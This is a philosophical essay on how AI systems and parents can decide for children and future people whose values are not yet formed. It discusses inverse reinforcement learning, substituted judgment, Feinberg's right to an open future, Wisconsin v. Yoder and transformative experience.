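# How AI systems should act for people whose values are not yet formed

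## What is different about acting for someone whose values are not yet formed?

People often have to decide for others, as doctors do for unconscious patients and parents do for their children. The usual approach is to find out what the other person wants, or would want, and do that. This is harder for children, adolescents and people not yet born, because many of the values by which they will judge their lives do not exist yet, and what others do now helps to form those values. Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem as it arises in families, schools and hospitals, but it now arises for AI systems too, because parents use them to plan and children talk to them.

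Suppose the parents of a ten-year-old girl ask an AI assistant to plan her schooling and free time for the next few years. They tell it which schools are in reach, what they can afford and what she currently likes, which is drawing, her best friend and football at break. The assistant returns two plans. Under one, she goes to a school with a strong music department and practises the violin most afternoons. Under the other, she goes to the local school with her friend, joins a football club and has plenty of time to herself. Both plans are safe and affordable, and she would probably be happy enough under either. But eight years of playing in orchestras may make music so important to her that she finds a life without it hardly worth having, while she may never think about music if she spends those years playing football.

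The request is plausible, since many parents already use AI to help raise their children. In Lurie Children's *AI and Parenting*, a 2026 survey of more than 1,000 American parents, 81% had used AI for parenting tasks, and 43% of those did so every week. Some of this help is simple. The Straits Times' *Can AI apps be a mum's second brain?* (2026) describes Lisa Green, who uses an assistant called Ollie. Her five-year-old could not borrow a library book because the family had missed that the due date changed from week to week. A reminder about library books has little effect on a boy's values, but a plan for eight years of a girl's life changes hers.

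### Known, unknown and unformed values

The girl's aunt has said that she wants to retire early and live by the sea, so an assistant that manages her savings can aim for that. The girl's grandfather, who has just moved in and says little about himself, has settled tastes and convictions, but they are unknown to the assistant. The girl's own values are still unformed. The assistant cannot discover what she will think at twenty-five about music, work, religion or having children, because she does not have those views yet, and their content depends partly on which plan her parents choose.

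For the grandfather, the assistant can learn from what he does. Economists call preferences read off from choices "revealed preferences", and Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe how machine learning took over the idea. The system looks for a reward function, which is simply a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for what the person wants more. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system watches someone's behaviour and works backwards to the reward function that would best explain it. Since people are not perfectly consistent, the most common version assumes that they choose better options more often, though not always:

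$$P(c) \propto \exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)])$$

Here P(c) is the probability that the person makes choice c, and E[U(c)] is the utility they can expect from it. β measures how reliably the person picks what they prefer. When β is zero, the choices are random, and as β grows, they come closer to always being the best available. If the grandfather goes to the chess club rather than the cinema on nine free evenings out of ten, and β is 1, the chess club's expected utility is about 2.2 higher than the cinema's, because exp(2.2) is about 9. The assistant can then use this estimate to plan his week.

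This can go wrong in several ways. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people depart from their own interests systematically, not just at random, and that the same behaviour can fit very different accounts of what someone wants, even the absurd account that he is trying to frustrate his own preferences. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes the more general point that behaviour is incomplete evidence of a person's values. Still, the grandfather does care about some things and not others, so a guess about him can be wrong, and he can say when it is.

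Now run the same arithmetic on the girl. If she picks football over drawing nine times out of ten, the assistant gets 2.2 again, and the number may be quite accurate. It describes a ten-year-old. The plan is largely for the sake of somebody older, and her values can be written as

$$V = f(g, a, e)$$

where g is what the girl is like now, a is the plan and e is everything else that happens to her. For the grandfather, V hardly depends on a, so the assistant can estimate his values first and choose a plan afterwards. For the girl, the assistant would have to know the plan to know the values, and know the values to choose the plan.

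More data would not fix this. An assistant that knew f perfectly could correctly tell the parents that their daughter would grow up to love music if she went to the music school, but not if she went to the local school. The parents would still not know which of these two possible women's values the plan should serve.

Adults' values may not be fully formed either. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) draws on decades of psychology and economics to argue that people construct their preferences as they go along, and do not just reveal them. People judge the same medical treatment differently when a doctor describes it by survival rates instead of death rates. They often come to like something more after choosing it, especially if their preference was weak at first. On this view, even asking people what they want can change it. So the grandfather's preferences are not fixed either,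 and an assistant that keeps suggesting chess may be causing him to like it more.

The objection seems partly right. Everyone has some values that are unknown and some that are unformed, and the difference is a matter of degree. But the degree matters a lot, and research on children suggests that values are still unformed to a large degree at ten. *Value incoherence precedes value change* draws on earlier research which found that children become more likely to report a coherent set of values as they get older, especially between six and ten. In middle childhood they are also more likely to rate all values as moderately important, which gives a planner little guidance. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* cites evidence that values are least stable in childhood, with changes visible within a few months to two years.

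The girl already has some values, though others are still unformed. Researchers used to assume that values develop in adolescence, but *The Motivational Aspect of Children's Delayed Gratification* cites studies from the decade or so before it that found meaningful value systems in children as young as five. How those early values turn into later ones is less clear, because few studies have followed the same children over time. *Children's personal values and their behavior in the classroom* is one attempt to fill that gap, with Swiss pupils in their first two years of school. The girl's parents know that she loves her friend, but they may not know that she is unhappy in class. Whether she will want a life built around music is not yet settled.

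### Substituted judgment and best interests

Medical ethics and law offer two standards for making decisions on behalf of people who cannot decide for themselves, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains. Under substituted judgment, the decision-maker respects the patient's autonomy by trying to work out what the patient would have chosen in these circumstances if able to. Under best interests, the decision-maker does what is good for the patient, which in practice has meant general goods such as comfort, freedom from pain and the development of physical and mental capacities. The orthodox view puts the patient's own written instructions first, then substituted judgment, and uses best interests only when there is too little evidence of what the patient would have chosen.

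*In the Matter of John Storar* (Wachtler, 1981), a ruling by New York's highest court, covers two cases that show the difference. Brother Fox, an 83-year-old member of a Catholic religious order, was in a permanent vegetative state on a respirator. John Storar had terminal cancer and could have died sooner from loss of blood. The court allowed Fox's guardian to refuse treatment but not Storar's. According to Casebriefs' *In re Storar*, the court distinguished the cases because Fox had once been competent and had made his wishes known. Storar had never been competent, and the court treated his guardian like a parent, who may not refuse lifesaving treatment for a child.

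The girl is closer to Storar than to Fox because she has no earlier competent self to consult. But a qualification in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry fits her fairly well. A child may be unable to weigh a complicated decision and still have what the entry calls the "starting points" of one, such as a deep attachment to certain people or to painting or dancing. Someone deciding for her should try to see things from her point of view and not settle for whatever a reasonable person would want. They need not follow her view, though, since she may value something that would ruin other things she values. An infant has no such starting points, so trying to reconstruct its point of view makes no sense.

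Even for a child with rich starting points, substituted judgment fails when the decision is about the distant future. We can't say what she would choose if she were competent without first assuming what kind of adult she will become. If we assume she will become a violinist, for example, she would choose the music school.

The best-interests standard works better, up to a point. It requires the parents to make sure that she sleeps, learns to read and is not miserable, whatever she turns out to value, and this would rule out many bad plans. Beyond those basics it has the same problem, because on any reasonable theory of well-being, much of what is good for a person is succeeding at what she cares about. Which plan is better for her then depends partly on what she will care about, and that depends on the plan. A parent could avoid this circularity by holding that music is simply a better thing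 to love than football, and some philosophers would accept such a judgment. But it would still be the parent's judgment, or the assistant's, and nobody should present it as a discovery about the girl.

### What a plan can change

*The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (Millum, 2014) separates four things that an upbringing can affect, which helps to describe more exactly what the two plans would do to her. Millum drew up the list to criticise the philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea that children have a right to an open future, but it is useful whether or not one accepts that right.

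- Capacities are the general abilities that a person needs in order to run her own life, such as the ability to reason about what to do in the light of her values. Neglect can stunt them.
- Skills are more particular: speaking a language, reading, playing an instrument, picking up social cues. Some are very hard to acquire after childhood.
- Options are the courses of action she could actually take. They depend on her capacities and skills and also on outside circumstances such as money.
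- Preferences are what she decides by. Millum includes both desires and values here, from tastes in food to moral ideals and religious views. It is often worth keeping the two apart, since a preference may concern a single choice while a value is a more lasting standard for what is worth wanting.

Neither plan threatens the girl's capacities. The music school teaches her a skill she could hardly learn at thirty, which gives her the option of playing professionally. It also closes off some options, because practice takes time she could spend on other things. Both plans also shape her preferences, through the people she meets and the things her teachers praise. This effect on her preferences is easy to miss because it can leave all her options open. If she learns to find music dull, she won't become a musician even though she is free to.

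### How AI systems come into it

An AI system most clearly affects a child whose values are not yet formed when it helps plan for her. Her parents may make the final decision, but if the assistant offers two plans, they will probably choose one of them and not think of a third.

A system can also talk to the child directly. Herbert, Lister and colleagues (*Talking to machines*, 2026) surveyed 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17 for the country's online safety regulator and found that 78% had used an AI assistant. Among those who had used an assistant or an AI companion (a chatbot that its makers sell as a friend or source of support), 33% had asked for advice about what to do in a situation. The sample came from an online panel, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, but there is little doubt that the practice is common. Such conversations mainly affect the child's preferences, rather than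 their schooling or finances. These effects are more worrying if the developer trained the system to satisfy preferences that the system itself can change.

Systems also keep records of children and use those records to make predictions about them. In the survey by Herbert and colleagues, 32% of the young users had shared personal or sensitive information, including photos (20%) and secrets (12%). A record can affect a child later without changing her. If a school or an employer relies on a forecast based on what she typed at eleven, she loses options because of what other people believe about her.

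AI systems influence values most slowly at the scale of whole societies. If many people rely on systems that embody the values of one period, those systems may pass the values on to people who had no part in choosing them. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) modelled how social norms change when people use AI frequently. They warn of value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes so fixed that it is very unlikely to be revised later, and find the risk most prominent where the systems do not adapt as norms change.

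### Children, adolescents and future people

The ten-year-old exists, and she can say that she hates the violin. How much should that count? In *Childhood and Personhood* (2003), Tamar Schapiro describes a father who lets his two-year-old choose her pyjamas but will step in if she picks a pair too thin for a cold night. Schapiro calls the child's voice consultative rather than authoritative, because her father listens to her but keeps the final say. Howard Cohen, whom Schapiro discusses as a defender of equal rights for children, thinks this is unfair. Adults who cannot follow a contract hire a lawyer and keep the right to ignore the advice, and Cohen would let children rely on advisers in the same way from a very young age.

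An AI assistant could make Cohen's proposal easier to carry out, so it matters whether the proposal is sound. If adults may overrule children only because children choose badly, a good enough adviser would remove much of the reason for overruling them. Schapiro rejects that justification. She argues that a child is "not yet herself", because she is still working out the standpoint from which she will speak for herself, and so her choices are not yet fully her own. Better advice does not change that. Cohen's comparison with a lawyer has a further problem, because a lawyer usually leaves the client's aims alone, while an adviser who is with a child from the age of six will influence what her aims become.

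Overruling adolescents is harder to justify. A sixteen-year-old may have held religious or political convictions for years, and the evidence in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* even suggests that values about tradition and security are steadier in adolescence than in young adulthood. But Kanwal and Tran cite research that adolescents are unusually sensitive to rewards and to their peers. An assistant acting for a sixteen-year-old therefore has to respect some values she already holds without mistaking a passing enthusiasm for one of them. This is difficult because her behaviour in any given month may look much the same in both cases.

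People not yet born can't tell us what they value, and they have made no choices we could infer it from. We have only general knowledge about human beings to go on. Kanwal and Tran report that people in different cultures organise their values around a few shared dimensions, such as security, achievement and benevolence, so people in 2100 will probably care about those too. How they will rank them is much harder to guess, because values also differ between generations and seem to depend on the conditions people grow up in. The girl's parents can at least change the plan next year if she is miserable, but most of the people making decisions today will be dead before anyone born in 2100 can object.

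## Is there a child's right to an open future?

Joel Feinberg's 1980 essay "The Child's Right to an Open Future" gives the best-known account of what adults owe to a person who cannot yet choose for herself. Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, argued that a child already has some rights she can use only as an adult, which others can violate before she is old enough to object. The idea looks well suited to people with unformed values, because parents can leave a choice open for a child without knowing what she will want. Philosophers disagree about whether this right exists and, if it does, how much it covers.

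### Rights held in trust

Feldman (2021), in *Vaccination and the Child's Right to an Open Future*, follows Feinberg in sorting rights by who has them. Adults and children share some rights, such as the right against assault. Only adults have others, including the right to vote and the right to practise one's religion, since a baby has no religion to practise. Other rights belong mainly to children. Some of these are what Feinberg called dependency rights, such as those to food, shelter and protection. The rest are rights-in-trust, which resemble adult rights of choice, but the child cannot exercise them yet, so adults have to save them for her.

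Feinberg thought that people could violate a child's right before the child was able to use it. His example was a two-month-old baby's right to walk down the pavement. The baby can't walk yet, so nobody could block his way, but someone who cut off his legs would violate the right immediately, because he would grow up with no chance to use it. Feinberg thought the same was true of other adult rights, including the right to choose one's religion.

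Feinberg wrote that the person who will use these rights "does not exist yet, and perhaps he never will" (quoted in Murdoch, 2014, *Re-defining an Open Future*). Even so, parents must protect that future adult's autonomy now, which often means overruling the child. If a seven-year-old boy who wanted to stop learning to read were allowed to, he would close off many options for the adult he may become, whose wishes nobody can consult.

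### An Amish education

Feinberg applied the idea to *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, which the U.S. Supreme Court had decided eight years earlier, in 1972. Wisconsin required children to attend school until sixteen. Three Amish parents in Green County, Jonas Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy, stopped sending their children after the eighth grade, when Frieda Yoder and Barbara Miller were fifteen and Vernon Yutzy was fourteen. The county court fined each parent five dollars. The parents believed that high school would teach competition and worldly success, and would take the children away from farm and church at the age when they had to learn to live as Amish adults. Their lawyer had suggested a compromise that Pennsylvania already allowed, in which the children would attend classes for three hours a week and spend the rest of the time on farm and household work. The state superintendent rejected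 it as not substantially equivalent to ordinary schooling.

The Court ruled for the parents. Chief Justice Burger's majority opinion relied on their right to practise their religion, combined with parents' traditional interest in directing their children's upbringing. John Hostetler, an expert on Amish society, had testified that compulsory high school would ultimately destroy the Old Order community. The majority thought Wisconsin had shown little to outweigh this, because one or two more years of school would hardly make the children better citizens or better able to support themselves.

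Wisconsin had also argued on the children's behalf that an exemption might let parents take away their children's chance to choose between Amish life and the outside world. Burger answered that if the state forced the children to attend school, it would itself "in large measure influence, if not determine" their religious future. According to Murdoch, Feinberg thought this missed the point, since the state should step in to give the child the best opportunity to decide for herself, not to steer her towards a different religion.

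Burger's remark has more force than Feinberg allows. Experts testified that Amish teenagers learn to be Amish by doing the work, during the same years that Wisconsin wanted them in a classroom. If so, two years of high school would make it easier for Barbara Miller to become an engineer and harder for her to become an Amish farmer or housewife. She could not spend those years in a way that left both futures equally open.

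Justice Douglas dissented in part in Wisconsin v. Yoder. He agreed with the result for Jonas Yoder because Yoder's daughter Frieda had testified that her own religious beliefs kept her out of school. But nobody had asked Barbara Miller or Vernon Yutzy for their views, and he wanted new hearings at which they could speak. He wrote that a child might want to be "a pianist or an astronaut or an oceanographer" and would have to break with Amish tradition to do it. He also cited psychologists who held that a fourteen-year-old's moral judgment is close to an adult's, so his objection was partly about values that these teenagers might already hold. The majority replied that the children were not parties to the case, and that Wisconsin had never claimed their parents were keeping them out of school against their will.

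Justice White wrote more directly about values the children did not yet have. He thought the state could legitimately prepare them for lives they might later choose, such as those of a nuclear physicist or a ballet dancer. He still joined the majority, though he found the question close. The children had eight years of schooling, and the state had not shown that those who left then would be unable to learn more as adults. He said the case would have been very different if the parents had refused all schooling.

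In *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, Bandman (2001) is surprised that Feinberg sided with White. Feinberg had written that an education that fits a child for only one way of life "forecloses irrevocably his other options". Yet he also thought the difference between eight and ten years of school was minor for the child and possibly crucial for the sect. Bandman finds this inconsistent. He asks how many pupils who miss the ninth and tenth grades ever go back for the eleventh and twelfth, which they would normally need for college. He would prefer a right to develop, which includes care, nurture and enlightenment as well as liberty.

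Douglas's opinion cites Hostetler's finding that 30% of members left one Pennsylvania church, and other reports of rates of up to 50%. Leaving was therefore possible, at least in those communities, but the figures also give the state a stronger reason to care what schooling children have if they leave.

### The adult whom the upbringing makes

Feinberg based the right on two values, self-determination and self-fulfilment. Self-determination is the adult's authority to run her own life. Self-fulfilment is her well-being over her whole life, which he understood as the fulfilment of her own interests and inclinations.

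He saw that both seem circular, and Murdoch quotes him at length on this. If a woman's life is to be the product of her own choices, she must already have a self to make them. She can't have chosen that self without an earlier self, and so on without end. Self-fulfilment has a similar problem. Parents who want to develop their daughter's interests for her own good cannot first find out what is good for her, because that depends partly on which interests they decide to create. The parents of the ten-year-old with the two plans face this problem.

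Feinberg answered that the circle seems inescapable only because people imagine a child with no character who one day becomes an adult with a finished one. He argued that a child always has some character. By the time her parents begin to think about her education, heredity and early environment have already given her leanings, and her parents should respect them. From then on, she contributes to her own making to an "ever-increasing" degree. Parents who want her to be fulfilled should strengthen her basic tendencies as they appear at each stage.

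This seems a good answer to the claim that nobody can ever be self-determined. It gives parents less guidance than one might think, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose that the girl's love of music at ten is 3 on a scale from 0 to 10, and that it changes each year like this:

$$s_{t+1} = w_t s_t + (1 - w_t)\,m$$

Here s is her love of music in a given year, m is the pull of her surroundings (10 at the music school, 0 at the local school), and w is the share she contributes. If w rises in equal steps from 0.6 in the first year to 0.95 in the eighth, the product of the eight shares is about 0.12. Her love of music at eighteen is then about 9.2 if she went to the music school and 0.4 if she went to the local school.

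In each of those years she contributed more than her surroundings did, and her share kept growing, as Feinberg wanted. But only about an eighth of the result traces back to who she was at ten. The rest comes from the school, much of it indirectly, because the school had already shaped the earlier selves that contributed in later years. The numbers are invented, and more of an inborn temperament would survive if it influenced her anew each year. Still, a child can play a growing part in shaping herself and end up roughly as her parents intended.

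It is also doubtful that parents should always go along with a child's leanings. Millum points out that a lazy child still benefits from exercise and a shy one from practice with other people, and that nobody would admire parents who left their son to shape his own moral character. Parents also can't prepare a child for every possible interest. Feldman mentions a boy who discovers a love of ice hockey too late to play professionally. His parents couldn't have taught him every sport, instrument and language in case he turned out to want one of them.

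### From schools to genes

Dena Davis, a bioethicist, applied the right to genetics in the 1990s. For example, a young child cannot have children, but she will have the right to when she grows up, so she already has a right not to be sterilised. Davis extended this reasoning to choices that parents make before birth. She argued that genetic counsellors should not help deaf couples who want a deaf child, because the decision would confine the child to a narrow group of people and a limited choice of careers.

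Many others have since taken up the idea. In *The child's right to an open future*, Darby (2013) argued that circumcising boys without a medical reason violates this right. Feldman also lists its use in debates about cloning, cochlear implants, digital media and a vaccine against nicotine, where the question was whether children have a right to a future in which they can smoke.

The argument is harder to make when the choice comes before birth. If a couple select an embryo that will be deaf, the hearing child they might have had would have been someone else. The deaf child never had a hearing future to lose, so it is unclear whose options the couple have reduced. Mianna Lotz, in *Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future* (2006), observed that philosophers were far from agreeing on whether cloning or genetic selection could wrong a future child.

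Genetic choice also weakens Feinberg's answer to the circularity problem. He told parents to respect a child's natural inclinations, many of which are inherited. Parents who can choose their child's genes can therefore choose some of those inclinations. A couple could select for musical talent, raise their daughter as a violinist and truthfully say that they had followed her natural inclinations.

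### How open must the future be?

In a detailed 2014 critique of Feinberg's argument, Millum distinguishes three readings of the right. On the strong reading, adults must preserve, as far as feasible, every option that the grown child might permissibly choose. On the moderate reading, she need only be able to choose from some set of options, perhaps the especially important ones. The weak reading protects only the development of her capacity to reason and decide. Hardly anyone rejects the weak reading, but Millum thinks it settles few real disputes. Both plans for the ten-year-old, for example, easily satisfy it.

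Feinberg's words support more than one of these readings. He wrote that children should reach maturity "with as many open options, opportunities, and advantages as possible", which sounds strong. But he also described a violation as closing "certain key options", and in a passage Feldman quotes, he said that children plausibly have the right only in some respects, which the phrase does not specify. His view of the Amish case also fits the moderate reading better, since a child who finishes tenth grade surely has some options that a child who stops at eighth grade does not.

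Even so, Millum argues that Feinberg's method commits him to the strong reading. The method is to list the actions that each adult right of choice protects, work out which capacities, skills and options a person needs for those actions, and forbid anyone to remove them during childhood. The method doesn't single out a few options as the important ones, and Feinberg did not supply the further standard needed to do so.

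The strong reading has consequences that few people would accept. Adults' right to free political speech covers publishing newspapers and broadcasting on television. If children had a claim to the means of doing whatever this right protects, their parents or the state would have to give every eighteen-year-old a fortune. Millum offers two counterexamples to the weaker claim that adults must only avoid closing options. Graeme turns down a free baptism for his baby daughter, although the local sect only admits people baptised as infants. Shamina takes a good job in another city, where her son's new school is adequate but has no music lessons and teaches one fewer foreign language. Each parent has closed an option for good or made it much harder to take up, but neither seems to have violated anyone's rights.

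### Can anyone violate a right in advance?

The example of cutting off a baby's legs makes the right to an open future look more secure than it is, because the example has two features that most parenting decisions lack. First, the act violates the baby's present right to bodily integrity, and would be wrong even if he were never going to walk. Second, it destroys a capacity. As Millum notes, the boy loses the ability to walk, not just access to many possible walks. Similarly, a right to own property does not entitle anyone to a particular house. So the fact that parents may not cripple a child does not mean that they must provide music lessons.

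Millum also reconstructs a more formal argument from Feinberg's remarks. In slightly shortened form, it goes like this:

1. Adults have rights that protect certain choices, and nobody else may make those choices for them without a very strong justification.
2. A child who becomes an autonomous adult will have these rights.
3. So, without such a justification, nobody may make the protected choices for her when she is an adult.
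4. So, without such a justification, nobody may make them for her now.

The fourth line does not follow from the third. Respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide now. In Millum's example, Bailu asks to borrow Amitabh's pen for a week. He refused yesterday and would refuse tomorrow, but today he says yes, so she may take it. A small child does not yet make autonomous decisions, so there are none to respect. Millum accepts that respect might work differently for people who are not yet autonomous, but Feinberg needed to prove that it does.

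A defender of Feinberg could reply that delay does not excuse a wrong. Someone who hides a bomb with a thirty-year timer wrongs the people it kills, including those who were not born when he hid it. This shows that one can violate a right in advance, but that is not enough to defend Feinberg's view. The bomb's victims have a right to life when it goes off, whereas a woman of twenty-five has no right to play the violin well or to join a sect that will not accept her. If she can't do these things, nobody is violating her rights now, so nobody can have violated them in advance when she was ten.

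This suggests asking, as a rough test, whether the same loss would wrong her if someone imposed it on her as an adult without her consent. Sterilisation would, so Davis's example still holds, but the lack of a school orchestra clearly would not.

### A reasonable range of options

Critics and defenders have mostly moved away from the strong reading. In 2003 Claudia Mills argued against the right. Murdoch reports that she questioned whether anyone can keep a child's future open and whether doing so would be desirable. She discussed whether parents must expose their children to as wide a range of experiences as possible. Someone might doubt that they must, because a girl who spends a term each on the violin, football, chess and Mandarin can't really do any of them, and by then she may have missed the years in which she could have become good at one.

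Lotz's 2006 reply to Mills defends a more modest duty, in a passage that Millum quotes. Parents should help to provide "a range of feasible and valuable options" and develop the child's ability to find information, reflect critically and reach her own conclusions. In *From Chance to Choice* (2000), a book on genetics and justice, Allen Buchanan and colleagues had similarly asked for a "reasonable range" of opportunities and the skills to pursue them. David Archard called his version "satisficing", an economics term for aiming at enough rather than the most.

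These standards are sensible, and Millum finds them plausible, but he objects that they do not come from Feinberg's argument and now depend entirely on words like "reasonable" and "valuable". He notes that when Lotz works out what parents must do, she herself draws on quite different arguments, by Joseph Raz and Tamar Schapiro, about helping others to become autonomous.

One argument for the moderate reading starts from the value of choice. Being able to choose is of little use to someone who never has anything worth choosing, so whoever owes a child the capacity to choose also owes her some decent options. Millum agrees that the resulting position would be sensible. But the argument only works if we already know which options people are entitled to, so parents and officials can't use it to work out what those options are.

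Feldman suggests that the missing standard might come from what the political philosopher John Rawls called "primary goods", things that are normally useful whatever plan of life a person has. Rawls thought that people deciding for someone else should follow that person's settled preferences where they know them, and otherwise fall back on primary goods. This suits a child whose values are unformed, because it doesn't require guessing what she will come to want. Feldman's own example is vaccination, since a disease that kills or permanently disables a child ruins nearly every plan she could have had, from farming to ballet. Literacy would also be useful for nearly any plan.

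But Feldman assumes that the right exists and asks what follows from it, so he does not fill the gap in Feinberg's argument. Primary goods also help in roughly the same cases where the best-interests standard already worked well, so they give the ten-year-old's parents no reason to prefer one plan to the other.

In *No right to an open future*, Millum (2025) goes further than the earlier article and denies that children have any distinctive right of this kind, whether to non-interference or to help. He thinks some claims made in its name are justified, but that the child's interests or other uncontroversial rights can support them, and that talk of an open future only hides the considerations that matter. He discusses how the idea is applied to genetic testing for adult-onset disorders and to selection for disabilities.

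A child's interest in not catching measles seems enough to explain why she should be vaccinated, without any mention of her future autonomy. Genetic testing is harder to explain this way. Suppose parents could find out whether their six-year-old son carries the gene for an incurable disease that usually starts at forty. Some adults want to know such things about themselves and others would much rather not. Testing him now would take that choice away from him. We can call what he loses an interest, but it is specifically an interest in making the choice himself, and it matters because nobody knows which sort of adult he will be. Calling it an interest rather than a right may make it easier to override, since people usually give rights more weight, but the parents have the same reason not to test either way.

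Millum's alternative also has a problem with unformed values. Beyond basics such as health and reading, appealing to the ten-year-old's interests brings back the circularity that Feinberg described.

### Shaping what a child wants

So far the dispute has mostly been about options, but upbringing also changes what a child prefers, and Millum's objection about preferences may be his most important. A right-in-trust is supposed to be an adult right that can be violated during childhood. But adults have no right that others leave their preferences alone. Friends recommend books, preachers seek converts and political parties campaign, and none of them violates anyone's autonomy just by succeeding. If it is permissible to change what a woman wants when she is thirty, then influencing her at ten in ways that change what she will want as an adult cannot violate her adult rights in advance.

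Adults do have protection against certain methods of changing their preferences. It would normally be wrong to hypnotise a man without his consent so that he stopped wanting whisky, but there is nothing wrong with showing him the evidence that heavy drinking raises the risk of cancer. A car dealer may explain why a car fits a customer's needs, but Millum thinks it questionable at best to use hidden sales techniques that trigger automatic responses. The two methods in each pair may have the same effect on the person's preferences, so the wrong lies in the method used.

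An assistant could draw up a plan that left the ten-year-old free to become a musician but made it very unlikely that she would ever want to. Under a right modelled on adult autonomy, she would have no grounds for complaint unless the assistant used wrongful means. Feinberg was inconsistent on this point. Early in his essay he said that parents should try to pass on their values, but he later found the effect of upbringing on character troubling, almost paradoxical.

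Millum argues only that the right to an open future should not cover which values parents instil, and that any limits on this must have another basis. He thinks it plausible that parents who refuse to consider any alternative to their own views act wrongly, and he points out that a person whose parents taught her racial prejudice may feel its effects long after she has given up the beliefs.

That conclusion seems correct for the strong and moderate readings, but it is harder to apply to small children, because the rule about means comes from dealings between adults. Parents shape a three-year-old mostly by praise, example and routine, and can't do much by presenting evidence. Few people think they wrong her by singing to her every night until she loves music. Millum argues that manipulation is wrong because it disrespects a person's autonomy, and he accepts in a note that the worry therefore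 does not apply to young children who cannot yet decide on the basis of reasons. So the rule offers the least protection at the age when children are most easily influenced.

Lotz discusses an older child who wants to go to a church meeting although her parents are atheists, and argues that her right to an open future means they should not stop her. Millum replies that respect for the child's present wishes explains this just as well. She already has some ability to think for herself, and that ability deserves some respect and gives others a reason not to manipulate her.

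For the youngest children, the weak reading may be more useful than Millum suggests. He says that parents who brainwash a child until she cannot think for herself wrong her by damaging her capacity for autonomy, whatever they make her believe. The same reasoning should extend to less extreme cases. Two girls may grow up loving music equally, but only one may be able to ask seriously at twenty whether it is worth the sacrifices. A right to develop one's capacities gives the other girl grounds for complaint without anyone having to say which preferences a child ought to have. Murdoch reads Feinberg similarly, as allowing a religious upbringing so long as the child can choose her own idea of a good life once she is grown.

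### When the decision-maker is not a parent

Some of these objections depend on a parent making the decision. Graeme may refuse the baptism because he has a right to decide whether his daughter takes part in religious practices, and Shamina may take the job because her own interests count as well as her son's. The majority in the Amish case relied on the parents' freedom of religion. Murdoch discusses William Galston's criticism of Feinberg. Galston defends parents who choose religious schools by appealing to "expressive liberty", the freedom of people and groups to live by their deepest beliefs about what gives life meaning.

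A company that sells a planning assistant can't make these claims, because it is not raising a daughter in its own faith or trying to hold a family together through a job change. If its assistant left music schools off the list because they paid no commission, the company could not use Shamina's excuse.

The assistant can fairly claim to act for the parents only in what they asked for and understood. If they ask for a Catholic school and it finds one, it is helping them use their own liberty, as a tutor might. But if it also gives the girl a taste they never requested and don't know about, their right to bring her up as they see fit does not justify that.

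The state's position is different, because parents' liberties are largely liberties against the state. The U.S. Supreme Court quoted an earlier decision that the state has no general power "to standardize its children". Feinberg also held the state to a stricter standard than parents. He gave parents a privileged place because of their "special relations of intimacy and affection" with the child, but thought the state should ideally let the widest possible assortment of influences work on her equally, without adding its own. An education ministry that put the same AI assistant in every classroom would have trouble meeting that standard, even if the assistant never closed off any options. Millum allows that the state perhaps ought to be neutral in this way, but denies that this follows from a right to an open future.

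Other objections hold no matter who is acting. The step from the adult's autonomy to the child's is just as invalid when a company makes the decision, and a regulator who wants to require a "reasonable range" of options has no better way than a father to decide what belongs in it. Galston's point that families cannot help shaping their children applies only partly to companies. Anyone who deals with a child for years will influence her, but a company has much more choice about how often its product talks to her, and about what, than parents who live with her.

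Millum's point about preferences applies fully here. If adults have no right against companies influencing their tastes, then children have no such right in trust, and a company that shapes a child's values by honest means does not violate her right to an open future. Someone who thinks the company wrongs her has to show that its means were dishonest, or that it damaged her present interests or her ability to think for herself. They might also argue that only people who love a child and are responsible for her may shape her so deeply. Feinberg's remark about intimacy and affection suggests this view, but it explains why we trust parents, and a further argument is needed to show that nobody else may shape a child this way.

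## Whose judgment counts when a choice changes the person who will judge it?

Parents who cannot decide between two plans for their daughter might hope to judge their choice by what she later thinks of it. If she is glad at twenty-five that they chose the music school, they seem to have chosen well. This is retrospective endorsement, a person's later approval of a choice that someone else made for her. Relying on it would also avoid the circularity that troubled Feinberg, because the parents would only have to predict what she will think, not say what is good for her.

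But whether she becomes a violinist at the music school or a footballer at the local one, she will probably be glad she went to that school. If each plan tends to make her approve of it, her approval does little to show which plan was better.

In *Yes, we can! But should we?*, Fekete (2026), chief science officer of a company that measures brain activity, calls this problem "changing the judge". The paper is about future devices that might reshape experience by acting directly on the brain, though learning and therapy already change people's standards more slowly. For example, someone who asks for relief from grief may come to care less about the relationship he lost, and then be content with the treatment. Fekete argues that his contentment is not separate evidence that the treatment was a good idea, because the treatment helped produce it. Almost any intervention would count as a success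 if the later self always had the last word, but giving the earlier self a veto would stop people from choosing to become a different sort of person, which they often have good reason to do.

### Choices that change the chooser

L. A. Paul's 2014 book on transformative experience started much of the recent debate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Paul means experiences that both teach a person what something is like, which she could not have learned otherwise, and change her core preferences. Paul's main example is having a first child. In ordinary decision theory, people multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, but a woman deciding whether to have a child doesn't know what value to give motherhood, and her values may be different once she is a mother.

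Several philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little people can know about an experience before having it. Elizabeth Harman notes that someone who has helped to raise a much younger sibling already knows something about being a parent. Others argue that it would be reasonable to look into a box that everyone enjoys looking into, even if nobody can describe what they saw. These replies seem right but incomplete. The parents of the ten-year-old could likewise learn a good deal by talking to families with musical children, but they would still not know which of their daughter's two possible adult selves to please.

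Paul advises asking whether you want to discover who you would become. That may suit an adult who can also stay as she is, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that it doesn't help when both options are transformative. The ten-year-old girl is in that position because she will grow up and change whichever option is chosen.

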